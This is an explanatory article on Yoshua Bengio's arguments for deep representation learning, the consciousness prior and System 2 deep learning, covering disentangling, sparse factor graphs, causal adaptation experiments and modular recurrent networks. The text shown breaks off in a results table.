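# Yoshua Bengio on deep representation learning as a path to general AI

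## Why did Bengio think that learning representations would lead to AI?

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the approach behind most current AI. For years he headed the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), one of the field's main academic centres. From 2007 he argued that machines would come close to human intelligence by learning their own layered descriptions of data. From 2017 he argued that they would also need something like deliberate thought.

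Deep learning uses neural networks, programs that compute with numbers in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output contains few errors. A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel brightnesses. The first layer turns this list into another list of numbers, the second layer works on that list, and so on. Each of these lists is a representation of the photograph, and the numbers in it are called features.

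For a long time engineers designed most features by hand, and a learning program only mapped those features to an answer. In representation learning, the program also learns the features from data. Any learning program needs a prior, an assumption about the world that makes it favour some solutions over others. Bengio's argument for representation learning is largely about which priors to choose.

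### No learner is fully general

In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) start from the no-free-lunch theorem. Every learning method does badly on some distribution of data, so no learner, including the human brain, can be completely general. It therefore makes sense to decide which tasks matter, and they use the term "AI-set" for all the tasks an intelligent agent should be able to learn, such as seeing, hearing, planning and controlling a body.

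The AI-set is a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but Bengio and LeCun hoped that a short description might be enough to specify it. Their reason was an older example of LeCun's about the optic nerve. If every way of wiring its millions of fibres to the brain were equally likely, the genome could not hold the right wiring and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. Yet a very good wiring is easy to describe, because it simply keeps neighbouring points next to each other. The brain is in the same physical world that it has to model, so the useful assumption is also simple. This is one favourable case, and it hardly proves that the rest of intelligence is as easy to describe.

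Bengio and LeCun sorted research strategies into three, with names that show which they preferred. "Defeatism" is designing features or model structure by hand for each new task, which works quickly but never produces a general system. "Denial" is relying on a generic method because it can approximate any function in principle, while ignoring how many examples that would take. "Optimism" is looking for models that cover as much of the AI-set as possible with as little hand-specified knowledge per task as possible. This strategy needs broad priors, which reflect the general structure of the world, and avoids strong priors that fit a single task.

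### Why smoothness is not enough

Bengio, Courville and Vincent made the argument most fully in *Representation Learning* (2012), a review published in a journal the following year. They mainly criticised the family of methods that dominated machine learning in the 2000s, above all kernel machines with local kernels. These machines compare a new input with stored examples and give it an output close to those of its nearest neighbours. They rely on a smoothness prior, the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs.

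Smoothness is a reasonable assumption, but raw data often violate it. In an example from Bengio and LeCun, a letter W slides sideways across an image, and a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times as the W passes. A capital U also shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so a program that measures similarity pixel by pixel matches the U with the O. Such a method needs enough examples to cover every up and down of the function it is learning, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the number of these may grow exponentially with the number of causes that interact in the data.

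Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality, but the name is slightly misleading because, as Bengio and LeCun noted, the amount of variation matters more than the number of dimensions. Some functions of one variable vary too much for local methods to learn, even though many functions of many variables are smooth enough.

The review therefore adds nine other priors to make up for the limits of smoothness. Three concern the causes behind the data, which Bengio calls factors of variation, such as the lighting, shape and position of an object. The first is that data has several such factors, and most of what one learns about one of them holds however the others vary. The second is that abstract concepts build on less abstract ones. The third is that, at a high enough level of abstraction, the factors relate to each other in simple, often linear, ways, as in many laws of physics.

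Another two priors are reasons to expect learning to carry over from one problem to the next. The factors that explain the inputs often explain the desired answer too, so unlabelled data should help with labelled tasks, and different tasks tend to share factors. Two more describe the shape of the data. Real images occupy only a low-dimensional region of the space of possible pixel patterns, and different categories of object lie in separate regions with almost empty space between them. The remaining two are that neighbouring moments and places usually belong to the same category, and that only a few factors matter for any one input. Bengio and his co-authors expected the list to grow, and in 2017 he added what he called the consciousness prior.

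### Counting what features can distinguish

The prior that several separate factors explain the data leads to distributed representations, which describe things as combinations of many features that can vary separately. Hinton (1986) had already listed automatic generalisation to new situations as one of their advantages. The review supports the idea with a counting argument.

A program that stores 20 prototypes and assigns each input to the nearest one can distinguish 20 regions, and it needs another prototype to distinguish a twenty-first. In clustering, nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and Gaussian kernel machines, the number of regions likewise grows only in proportion to the number of parameters or examples. If the program instead describes each input with 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes, while the number of parameters still grows only in proportion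 to the number of features.

The million is a ceiling, though, and the program may come nowhere near it. Say that each feature records on which side of a straight line the input falls, which is roughly what a unit in the first layer of a network does. In a 2016 lecture, *Foundations and Challenges of Deep Learning*, Bengio showed three lines crossing in a plane. Three features have eight codes, but the lines make only seven regions, because no point in the plane has the eighth code. The chapter *Representation Learning* in the textbook *Deep Learning*, which Bengio wrote with Ian Goodfellow and Courville, contains the general formula. With n features and d numbers in each input, the most regions one can get is

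C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For 20 lines in a plane this is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, about 0.02% of the possible codes. The picture changes quickly as the inputs get richer:

| Numbers in each input | Regions from 20 prototypes | Most regions from 20 linear features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 211 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,351 |
| 10 | 20 | 616,666 |
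| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

In the bottom row, the 20 features need 420 parameters (20 weights and a threshold each), while the prototypes need 400. With about the same number of parameters, the features give a million regions instead of 20, but only because the inputs have 20 dimensions. For a fixed input dimension, the number of regions grows as a power of the number of features, which is much slower than exponential growth. Images have thousands of dimensions or more, so this limit may not have troubled Bengio much in practice.

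A more serious reservation is that a network could tell a million cases apart without getting them right. In the lecture, Bengio answered with an example about pictures of people, in which one feature detects whether the person wears glasses, another whether the person is female, and another whether the person is a child. If each of n features has about k parameters, the network needs on the order of n times k examples, because it can learn to detect glasses without seeing them on every kind of person. With 100 such features, it could handle 2^100 combinations, nearly all of them absent from its training data.

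This works only if each feature is meaningful on its own. If the right answer followed an arbitrary rule for each combination of features, the network would need examples of every combination and would lose its advantage. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville acknowledge a version of this limit in their textbook. A simple classifier on top of good features can pick out all cars or all green objects, but not the class made up of red cars and green trucks. They count this as a strength, because people rarely need such a class and having fewer functions available helps the system generalise.

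The counting argument holds only if the world has the right structure, as Bengio acknowledged. In the lecture he attributed the success of deep learning to luck, saying "we are incredibly lucky that we live in this world", which can be described by composing simple parts. He had some evidence that networks find such parts. Researchers in Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT trained a network to name types of places, such as beaches and offices, and then asked people what its internal units responded to. A large share of the units responded to something obvious, such as people, animals, tables or lighting, although the training labels named only the places. The textbook adds that many units have no such simple name.

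### What depth adds

A deep network combines features side by side within each layer and in sequence across layers, with each layer building on the features of the one before. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for stacking layers this way, re-use and abstraction.

Re-use is the more mathematical of the two arguments. Later layers can use the same intermediate result in many ways, and the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. Bengio and LeCun illustrated the benefit with parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A deep circuit can go along the string and update its answer at each digit, so 20 digits take about 20 simple gates. A two-layer circuit that lists all the odd cases needs more than half a million terms. A network with fewer parameters should in turn need fewer training examples. The theorems they cite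 prove that some functions have this property, but not that those needed for vision or language do. For that, Bengio again relied on the prior that the world is built in levels.

In the lecture, Bengio used a scanned document to illustrate abstraction. Its levels are pixels, strokes, characters, words and the meanings of words, followed by higher levels that nobody has quite defined, such as the point of a whole paragraph. Checking whether a word occurs in the document is trivial at the level of words and very hard at the level of pixels. More abstract features also stay the same under more changes to the input. For example, a word is still the same word in another typeface.

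### Disentangling is not invariance

Computer vision had long sought invariant features, which ignore irrelevant information. A cat detector, for example, should respond in the same way wherever the cat is, so it discards the cat's position. Bengio wanted features to do what he called disentangling, which means keeping both the cat's position and its identity in a form that lets one read off either without interference from the other.

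Bengio wanted to keep everything because nobody knows in advance what will be relevant. A speech recogniser needs the sounds of the words but not the speaker's identity, the microphone or the noise of the car, yet a later task may be to recognise the speaker. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, a paper about the challenges ahead, Bengio (2013) defined disentangling more exactly as being able to predict each factor from the representation by a simple transformation, such as a linear one, that ideally depends on only a few of the representation's elements. This definition doesn't require the factors to be statistically independent, and the prior about simple relations between factors presupposes that they can depend on one another.

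If a network could do this, he wrote, it would have almost solved the learning problem, because a new task would only require finding the few relevant features. That seems right, but "as many factors as possible" is a demanding standard. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville later called the brute-force version infeasible, since no representation can record every small object in the background of a scene. They show a network that had learned to compress and reconstruct camera images for a robotics task. Its average error per pixel was low, but it left out the ping-pong ball that the task was about, because the ball covered so few pixels.

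The theory also lacked an agreed training objective for disentangling. A classifier has an obvious one, to make fewer mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that the question of how to turn disentangling into a training criterion "remains clearly open". Their review described what a good representation would look like and gave ten hints for finding one, but no procedure that would reliably produce one.

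### The evidence in the review

Bengio and colleagues drew on many of the good results deep learning had achieved by 2012. On RT03S, a standard test of speech recognition, a deep network got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for an older system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. On ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 26.1% to 15.3%. A neural language model, which predicts the next word in a text, helped cut the word error rate on a test of newspaper text read aloud from 17.2% to 14.4%.

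These large gains are strong evidence against hand-designed features, but weaker evidence of why the learned features were better. The results most relevant to Bengio's explanation came from two 2011 contests in transfer learning, where a program has to reuse what it learned on one task for another. If learned features capture underlying factors that tasks share, representation learning should do especially well in such contests, and it won both. The winners also used unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without human labels.

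Unsupervised learning was central to the programme. Until 2006, researchers had found networks with many layers very hard to train, apart from one special type for images. Hinton's group then found a way to train them, and Bengio's group and others quickly followed. In this method, called unsupervised pre-training, the first layer learns the structure of unlabelled data, the second learns from the output of the first, and so on. The whole network is then trained with labels in the ordinary way. This fitted Bengio's theory well because the network first learns the factors behind the inputs, then finds the ones that matter for the task.

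Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained their ImageNet-winning network from scratch on labelled photographs, without unsupervised pre-training. Bengio and colleagues attributed its success to many ingredients, including fast graphics processors, a large number of labelled examples, artificially altered copies of the images, and randomly switching off units during training. They also reported that pre-training brought little or no improvement with enough labels and long enough training. They interpreted this as a sign that pre-training acts as a prior, which matters less when labelled data are plentiful. That is a fair reply, and it is consistent with the transfer results. Still, the most striking success in the review was much stronger evidence for learning layered features than for learning them without labels.

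Bengio's own experiments from this period also gave mixed results. His 2013 paper described a network trained on unlabelled Amazon reviews in which some units came to track the type of product and others whether the customer liked it, which looks like partial disentangling. It also described a task he had built with Caglar Gulcehre, in which a program must detect the objects in an image and then apply a logical rule to them, such as whether several belong to the same category. Every standard method they tried failed, including deep networks with unsupervised pre-training. The task became easy once they trained a middle layer to recognise the objects first, which suggests that a deep network could represent the solution but that training had trouble finding it without this help.

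### How near he thought the goal was

Bengio was confident that learning representations was the right direction, but he did not expect it to lead to AI soon. The 2013 paper lists four obstacles: scaling up computation, the difficulty of training, the amount of computation needed to draw inferences from probabilistic models, and disentangling. On scaling, he argued that models would have to be much bigger because human-level understanding of the world involves a great deal of knowledge. He also noted growing evidence that, with suitable safeguards against overfitting, "larger models systematically work better".

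Bengio did not predict that scale would be enough. He expected the computation to grow much faster than the size of the model. He and Yann Dauphin had also found that, for a fixed amount of training, each unit added to a large network removed fewer errors than the last, until adding a unit removed fewer errors than memorising one more example would. He thought disentangling was the most ambitious of the four challenges and the most likely to have far-reaching effects.

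In a January 2016 interview with Will Knight of MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Bengio said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made", and joked that the field should be called artificial stupidity. He thought machines were still far from reading a paragraph and answering any question about it. He said the big missing piece was unsupervised learning, and that researchers would also have to "marry" reasoning and logic with deep learning.

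In the lecture later that year, he again called unsupervised learning the biggest challenge. A two-year-old knows what a dropped ball will do without being taught physics, and no machine could match that. But he noted that people who trained a language model and then used it as the starting point for another system were already benefiting from unsupervised learning.

Early in 2017 an interviewer for Microsoft, which Bengio was advising, asked him how close human-like AI was. He said that one could guess things were moving in the right direction, but that no serious scientist should give a straight answer about timing. It might take five, 15 or 50 years, he said. The obstacles in view looked manageable to him, but they might be "just a mountain hiding other mountains".

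Bengio (2017) gave his most detailed list of those obstacles the same winter, in *Creating Human-Level AI*, presented at a conference in Asilomar, California, on 6 January. He named five ingredients for reaching AI through machine learning: lots of data, very flexible models, enough computing power, efficient inference and powerful priors. On a later slide, titled "Still Far Away", he wrote that all the industrial successes so far rested on purely supervised learning, and that the networks relied on surface patterns, such as green background vegetation as a sign that a picture contains an animal. The things he listed as still missing included the discovery of underlying causes, real understanding of language, and computers powerful enough for models that could hold human-level knowledge.

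In the slides, Bengio also criticized his own central idea, writing that disentangling the underlying factors was now "not specific enough" as an account of what a good representation is. He was trying out a narrower definition, which he had suggested in 2013 as one possible answer. Under this definition, the right factors are the aspects of the world that one can control independently of each other. A learner could discover these only by acting in the world, not by looking at photographs.

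## How does the consciousness prior work?

People can be aware of only a few things at once, yet they can use those few to make statements that are very likely to be true. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed building the same limit into neural networks. He hoped that a network that had to predict well from a handful of elements would learn concepts like the ones people have words for. This would narrow the goal of disentangling, which he had found too vague earlier that year.

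Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean being aware of something and able to report it in words. He leaves out subjective experience and the sense of self, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether a machine could feel anything.

The first version of the paper, from October 2017, proposed the limit as a bottleneck inside the network and as a regulariser, a constraint that steers training towards certain solutions. Bengio revised the paper heavily in December 2019, adding global workspace theory from neuroscience, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 and System 2, and the sparse factor graph, a mathematical statement of the assumptions about the world that underlie the bottleneck.

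### The workspace and the two systems

In global workspace theory, which comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our noticing. At any moment a few pieces of information enter a small working memory, and the brain broadcasts them to all of these processes. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), a longer account of the same ideas, gives the example of a fire, which one process may detect by smell and another by sight. Both have to send this information through the same workspace, so both need to put it in a form that the rest of the brain can use.

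System 1 is fast and intuitive, and its knowledge is hard to put into words, like a Go player's sense that a move is good. System 2 is slower and works through steps that a person can report, as in planning or reasoning. Bengio thought deep learning already did well at System 1 tasks and needed to be extended to System 2. Goyal and Bengio describe a driver who can chat on the usual way home but asks the passenger for quiet at an unexpected road block. If people use conscious attention mainly in new situations, copying it might help machines with out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on data unlike the training data.

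Bengio acknowledges that there are many competing theories of consciousness. This one may be wrong about the brain, but the bottleneck could still be useful in a machine. Experiments would then need to show that it is.

### From a large state to a small one

The bottleneck relies on attention, which Bengio had helped to introduce for machine translation with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho. A translation program needs to focus on different English words for each French word it produces. Each element it can choose from has a key, which is a list of numbers that identifies the element, and a value, which holds its content. The network produces a query, compares it with every key to get a score, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The output is the weighted average of the values:

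Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. This is soft attention, which mixes in a little of every value, whereas hard attention picks out single elements. Goyal and Bengio consider hard attention closer to human thought, but soft attention is easier to train.

Bengio puts attention between two descriptions of the same moment, a large one and a very small one. One of his examples is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. Nobody can predict every pixel of the fall, but it is often easy to see whether the blocks will end up on the floor. An agent watching the pile would go through these steps:

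1. An encoder F combines the new input x_t with its previous state to produce h_t = F(x_t, h_{t−1}). This is the unconscious state, which might include the colour and position of every block, the edge of the table and the lighting.
2. Attention selects a few elements to form the conscious state, c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, m_{t−1}, z_t). These might be the top block, its tilt and the edge of the table. The choice depends on the previous thought c_{t−1}, the memory m_{t−1} and random noise z_t. Because of the noise, the agent can consider different interpretations or plans in the same situation.
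3. The agent may store the thought, which updates the memory to m_t = M(m_{t−1}, c_t).
4. Later, a verifier V(h_t, c_{t−k}) compares the present state with a thought from k steps earlier. Its output could be the probability that the earlier thought was true, for example that the blocks would fall off.

A thought can therefore be about something far in the future, and it never has to predict pixels. The prediction errors also train the encoder. If no small set of elements predicts anything well, the encoder has to learn a different representation of the scene. The limit on attention thus acts as a prior that favors representations in which a few elements are enough to predict something well.

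Bengio also suggested a network that turns thoughts into sentences. A teacher's sentences could then provide clues about which concepts to learn, although he expected a thought to contain more than any sentence about it.

### Why the elements carry names

In an ordinary network the connections are fixed, so an input's position shows where it came from. With attention, an input can come from any element, so a value of 0.9 could be the height of a block or the brightness of a lamp. Bengio therefore wants the key to be passed along with the value as its name.

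Names are most useful when a prediction turns out wrong. Suppose the agent expected the red block to stay on the table, but it fell off. If the agent matched memories to events by overall similarity, it might never connect the prediction with the outcome, because the two differ, and so miss the errors it most needs to learn from. With a separate key for the position of the red block, it can find the old prediction and correct whatever produced it.

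A key can also indicate what type of thing an element is, so one computation can work on any element of the right type, much as a function in a computer program does. Goyal and Bengio give the example of a rule that if X is human and X is hungry, then X looks for food. A system that stores the rule in this form can apply it to people it has not encountered before. Bengio hoped this would lead to systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts.

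### What the bottleneck assumes about the world

Thinking about a few things at a time works well only if the world allows it. The 2019 revision states this assumption as a sparse factor graph, which is a way of writing the joint probability of many variables as a product of small terms:

P(S) = (1/Z) ∏ f_j(S_j).

S is the set of all the variables. Each factor f_j depends only on a small subset S_j and has a high value when the values of those variables are compatible. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A variable can appear in many factors.

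A full table of joint probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 free numbers. If 30 factors with three variables each are enough, the description needs only 240 numbers, eight per factor. But 240 numbers can describe only a tiny share of all possible distributions, and the learner still has to find the right 30 of the 1,140 possible triples. Reasoning can still take a lot of computation, since computing the normalizing constant Z directly means summing over all 1,048,576 combinations. Bengio would avoid this by never writing out the whole graph and using attention to explore only the parts that matter for the current goal, which is faster but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

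Bengio's main evidence for sparsity is language. A sentence can involve only a few concepts and still be almost certainly true, as in Goyal and Bengio's example, "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground." By contrast, they point out, three pixels are little help in predicting a fourth. This is good evidence that some descriptions of the world are much sparser than others, but weaker evidence that the important facts are all sparse, because people with a small working memory would speak in short sentences whatever the world was like. Goyal and Bengio limit the claim to knowledge that people can put into words and attribute the rest to System 1.

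The factor graph also sets Bengio's approach apart from much of the work on disentangling at the time, which trained features to be statistically independent. Bengio objects that "fork" and "knife" are separate concepts but tend to occur together. Suppose that 10% of scenes contain a knife, 10% contain a fork and 8% contain both. A model with independent features would predict both in only 1% of scenes. A single factor with four entries can record the true pattern while keeping the two concepts separate. A network could find some other pair of features that are independent, but these would probably be mixtures of knife and fork that no language has a word for.

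### What should attention look for?

Bengio concedes that his proposal lacks a training objective for attention. The obvious objective, choosing elements A and B so that B predicts A as well as possible (maximising log P(A|B)), would let attention settle on trivial facts. An agent could score perfectly by predicting forever that a white wall will stay white. Bengio suggests rewarding the agent for decisions that turn out well, or encouraging it to attend to many different things, but he leaves the question open.

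Bengio reports no experiments in the paper. He recommends starting with small artificial tasks, without language, to see whether the method finds the right concepts by itself.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), co-supervised by Bengio, tested part of the idea in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross a grid of 64 cells to a goal without stepping on lava. It planned each move by attending to at most eight cells and learned partly from reward, as Bengio had suggested. On layouts like those in training, it did no better than a similar agent that considered all 64 cells. It did clearly better on layouts turned by 90 degrees, with various amounts of lava.

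Bengio would expect this pattern, but it appeared only in small grid worlds. The agent also received its objects already separated, one per cell. The experiment therefore supports using the bottleneck to choose among known variables, but it hardly tests whether the bottleneck helps a network discover such variables in the first place, which was the prior's main purpose.

### Can a prior make disentangling possible?

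Between the two versions of Bengio's paper, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning to disentangle factors from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, suppose that two independent factors, size and brightness, each follow the same bell curve around zero. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model built on these new factors can generate exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so a program trained only on the images can't determine which pair is the real one. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

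Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with six settings and 50 random starting points each. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Models with higher scores didn't reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task, although the researchers warn that better-disentangled models might have given a different result. An extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models.

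This partly supports Bengio, who had always said that learning needs priors. All six methods pushed features towards independence, a goal he rejects, and the theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Sparsity alone doesn't get around the theorem either, because fully independent variables form the sparsest factor graph, with one variable per factor. In the example above, the real factors and the mixtures are equally sparse.

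Sparsity can help when the factors do affect each other. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, who credit Bengio's talks as an inspiration, used the example of a tree, a robot and a ball. The robot can kick the ball but can't move the tree, and a remote control affects only the robot. If a model mixes the objects' positions together, it needs more connections to explain how they move, so a preference for few connections rules the mixture out. The researchers proved that under certain conditions this preference is enough to recover the true factors, up to their order and scale. Their method beat earlier ones on artificial data.

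The conditions are demanding, though. The learner has to observe actions or changes over time that affect the factors in sufficiently varied ways. A later version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), dropped some of the restrictions but still excluded direct links between factors at the same moment. Bengio's own example, a factor that connects a knife and a fork in a single scene, is such a link, so the proof doesn't cover it.

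Real data pose a further problem. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings determine the images, apart from noise, and a simple network trained with labels can recover all five. None of the methods they tried, from three families that aim to recover such causes without labels, did so consistently. One method's recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. None of these methods is the consciousness prior, but the result suggests that a proof under ideal conditions is still far from a working method.

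### Why not add logic to a neural network?

A thought that links a few named concepts looks much like a fact or rule in symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers wrote knowledge down as logical statements. Bengio doubts, however, that a neural network could recognise the concepts and leave the reasoning to a logic program. He argues that such a system would lose the ability to handle uncertainty, to let goals and background knowledge influence each step, and to generalise through distributed representations.

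The point about uncertainty is the weakest because, as Goyal and Bengio acknowledge, rules can have probabilities attached. They reply that such systems still lack distributed representations. A symbol for "cat" has nothing in common with a symbol for "dog" unless someone specifies the connection, while a network can apply much of what it learned about one animal to the other through the features they share.

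Search is another difficulty, because the number of possible plans or explanations can be astronomical. Goyal and Bengio argue that people can reason only because System 1 suggests a few promising candidates. A logic program that received only finished concepts from the network would have to search without this help. Bengio therefore wanted to build System 2 out of neural networks with attention, so that intuition could guide every step of reasoning.

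## What did the 2019 keynote say deep learning lacked?

Bengio gave his keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver on 11 December 2019. He asked whether ever larger datasets, models and computers would be enough. One slide read "Just get a bigger brain?" He thought progress had been amazing but AI was still far from human level. Systems needed too many examples, depended on labels that people supplied, and made stupid errors.

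Two months earlier, in *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning*, a lecture he gave remotely to Peking University on 8 October 2019, he had written that the dream behind his own programme, discovering and disentangling high-level explanatory variables, was "far from achieved". He also noted that networks trained on labelled photographs learned much better top-level features than networks trained without labels. He argued that this was because the category names give the learner clues about which concepts matter. This contrasts with the hope in the 2012 review that unlabelled data would reveal the factors.

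In the abstract of the keynote, Bengio called for an "expansion of deep learning" from System 1 to System 2 tasks, rather than for abandoning deep learning. He argued that the demands of reasoning and planning would push networks towards the high-level concepts he had always wanted them to learn.

### Three connected gaps

Bengio thought deep learning lacked, first of all, out-of-distribution generalisation. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and researchers often shuffle their data to make this true. Goyal and Bengio quote Léon Bottou's remark that nature doesn't shuffle data, so researchers shouldn't either. A robot meets different data when it enters another building, when other agents act, or when it learns to go somewhere new. Without the standard assumption, however, nothing follows about how well a learner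 will do on new data, so another assumption has to replace it.

The second gap was higher-level cognition, in which Bengio included concepts like those people have words for, the ability to combine them, and an understanding of causes. He was especially interested in systematic generalisation to combinations that would never appear in training, even with infinite data. One of his examples was that a person can think of escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest without having seen it done. The networks of the time did poorly on combinations of words or concepts that researchers had held back from training.

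The third was the perspective of an agent that acts, builds a model of the world and looks for knowledge. Someone who only watches will see rain and open umbrellas together and can't easily tell which causes which, but opening an umbrella on a dry day quickly shows that umbrellas don't cause rain. The three gaps are connected because actions change the data, and those changes are simple when described in terms of causes.

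### When the world changes, most of it stays the same

Bengio proposed replacing the old assumption with what he called the localised change hypothesis, that a change in the data usually comes from a change in only one or a few mechanisms. A mechanism here is a rule by which some variables influence another, such as the effect of rain on umbrellas. He reasoned that a physical action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things, and everything else that changes is a consequence.

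This can only be true of a good description. Switching off a lamp changes nearly every pixel of a camera image, but just one variable in a representation that has a variable for the lamp. As evidence, Goyal and Bengio note that people can often explain a change in a single sentence. When people can't, they may invent a word that makes a short explanation possible.

Suppose a learner keeps each mechanism in a separate module with its own parameters. When one mechanism changes, the other modules are still correct. The learner has to relearn only a few parameters, so a few new examples should be enough.

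An example with rain and umbrellas shows why the choice of modules matters. Say it rains on 20% of days, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. One learner stores these three numbers. Another stores the same facts in reverse: umbrellas appear on 26% of days, and it rains on 69% of days with umbrellas and 3% of days without. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly. If the climate shifts and it rains on 60% of days, the first learner has to change one number, from 20% to 60%, while the second has to change all three, to 58%, 93% and 14%.

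The difference grows with the number of values. If A causes B and each can take ten values, A has 9 free probabilities, because the tenth follows from the rest, and B has 9 for each value of A, or 10 × 9 = 90.

| | Correct order: A, then B given A | Reversed order: B, then A given B |
|---|---|---|
| Free numbers in total | 9 + 90 = 99 | 9 + 90 = 99 |
| To relearn if only P(A) changes | 9 | up to 99 |
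| To relearn if only the effect of A on B changes | up to 90 | up to 99 |

The last row matters for the experiments below because the advantage nearly disappears when the change affects the link between cause and effect instead of the cause itself.

### Learning which variable is the cause

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested two variables with ten values each. They trained one model with the correct causal direction and one with the direction reversed on plenty of data from one distribution, and the two then predicted equally well. Next, they changed P(A) at random and fed both models new examples one at a time. They repeated this for 100 starting distributions, with 100 changes to each.

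The correct model adapted faster. The difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and then faded, because both models learn the new distribution given enough data. It is therefore easier to tell cause from effect with a small sample than with a large one, which is unusual in machine learning.

Bengio and his co-authors then turned the speed of adaptation into a training objective. Their program has a single adjustable number γ, and σ(γ), which always lies between 0 and 1, is its estimated probability that A causes B. In each round, both models adapt to a few examples from a changed distribution. Let L(A→B) and L(B→A) be the probabilities that the two models gave to those examples along the way. The loss is

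R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)],

and its slope with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A). If the estimate stands at 50% and the correct model did better by Δ = 2, the slope is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38, so training increases γ. Starting from 50%, the estimate approached 100% within 500 rounds, both with 10 values per variable and with 100.

In the part closest to disentangling, the researchers hid A and B from the learner and showed it only two mixtures of them, made by rotating the pair through 45 degrees. Mixtures of this kind, like the one of size and brightness, make disentangling impossible in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. The learner still found the angle that undid the rotation, up to the order and sign of the variables, because changes in the distribution supplied the information that a fixed set of data lacks.

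The result is neat, but the problem was tiny. The encoder that undid the rotation had one adjustable number, whereas an encoder for photographs has millions. Most of the experiments had only two variables. In the tests of causal direction, the researchers changed only the cause, which is the case where the counting argument is strongest.

A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020), showed how much that choice mattered. The researchers called the counting argument "not rigorous", because the usual guarantees for this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many must change. If the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the reversed model, where K is the number of values, so the original finding stands. If the effect changes, the reversed model can adapt faster, as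 it did in simulations with 20 values and starting distributions drawn as in the first study. Averaged over a few changes of each kind, the correct model still adapted faster.

Fast adaptation is therefore useful evidence about causes but not a reliable test of them. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later tested larger models and found that causal models adapted slightly faster than other modular models, with updates concentrated in the modules whose mechanisms had changed.

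### Splitting a network into modules

The other main experiment was about the network's structure. Bengio argued in the October lecture that in an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in every relationship between the variables, so learning something new disrupts what the network has already learned. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built a network in which most parts don't interact most of the time. Bengio was one of the paper's two senior authors.

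"Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" starts from the LSTM, a standard network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. It divides this memory into several modules, typically six, each with its own weights. At every step, each module uses attention to score how relevant the new input is to it, compared with an empty input. The highest-scoring modules, for example four of the six, update their memories, and the rest stay unchanged. The active modules then use attention again to read from the others. This loosely implements the consciousness prior, with a few modules active at a time and little communication between them.

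In one task, the network had to read ten digits, wait through a run of blanks, and repeat the digits. In another, it had to recognise handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Training used 50 blanks and images of 14 × 14 pixels, and the tests used more blanks and larger images.

| Test | Modules (4 of 6 active) | LSTM (600 units) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error, 50 blanks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
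| Copying error, 200 blanks | 0.00 | 3.56 | 0.54 |
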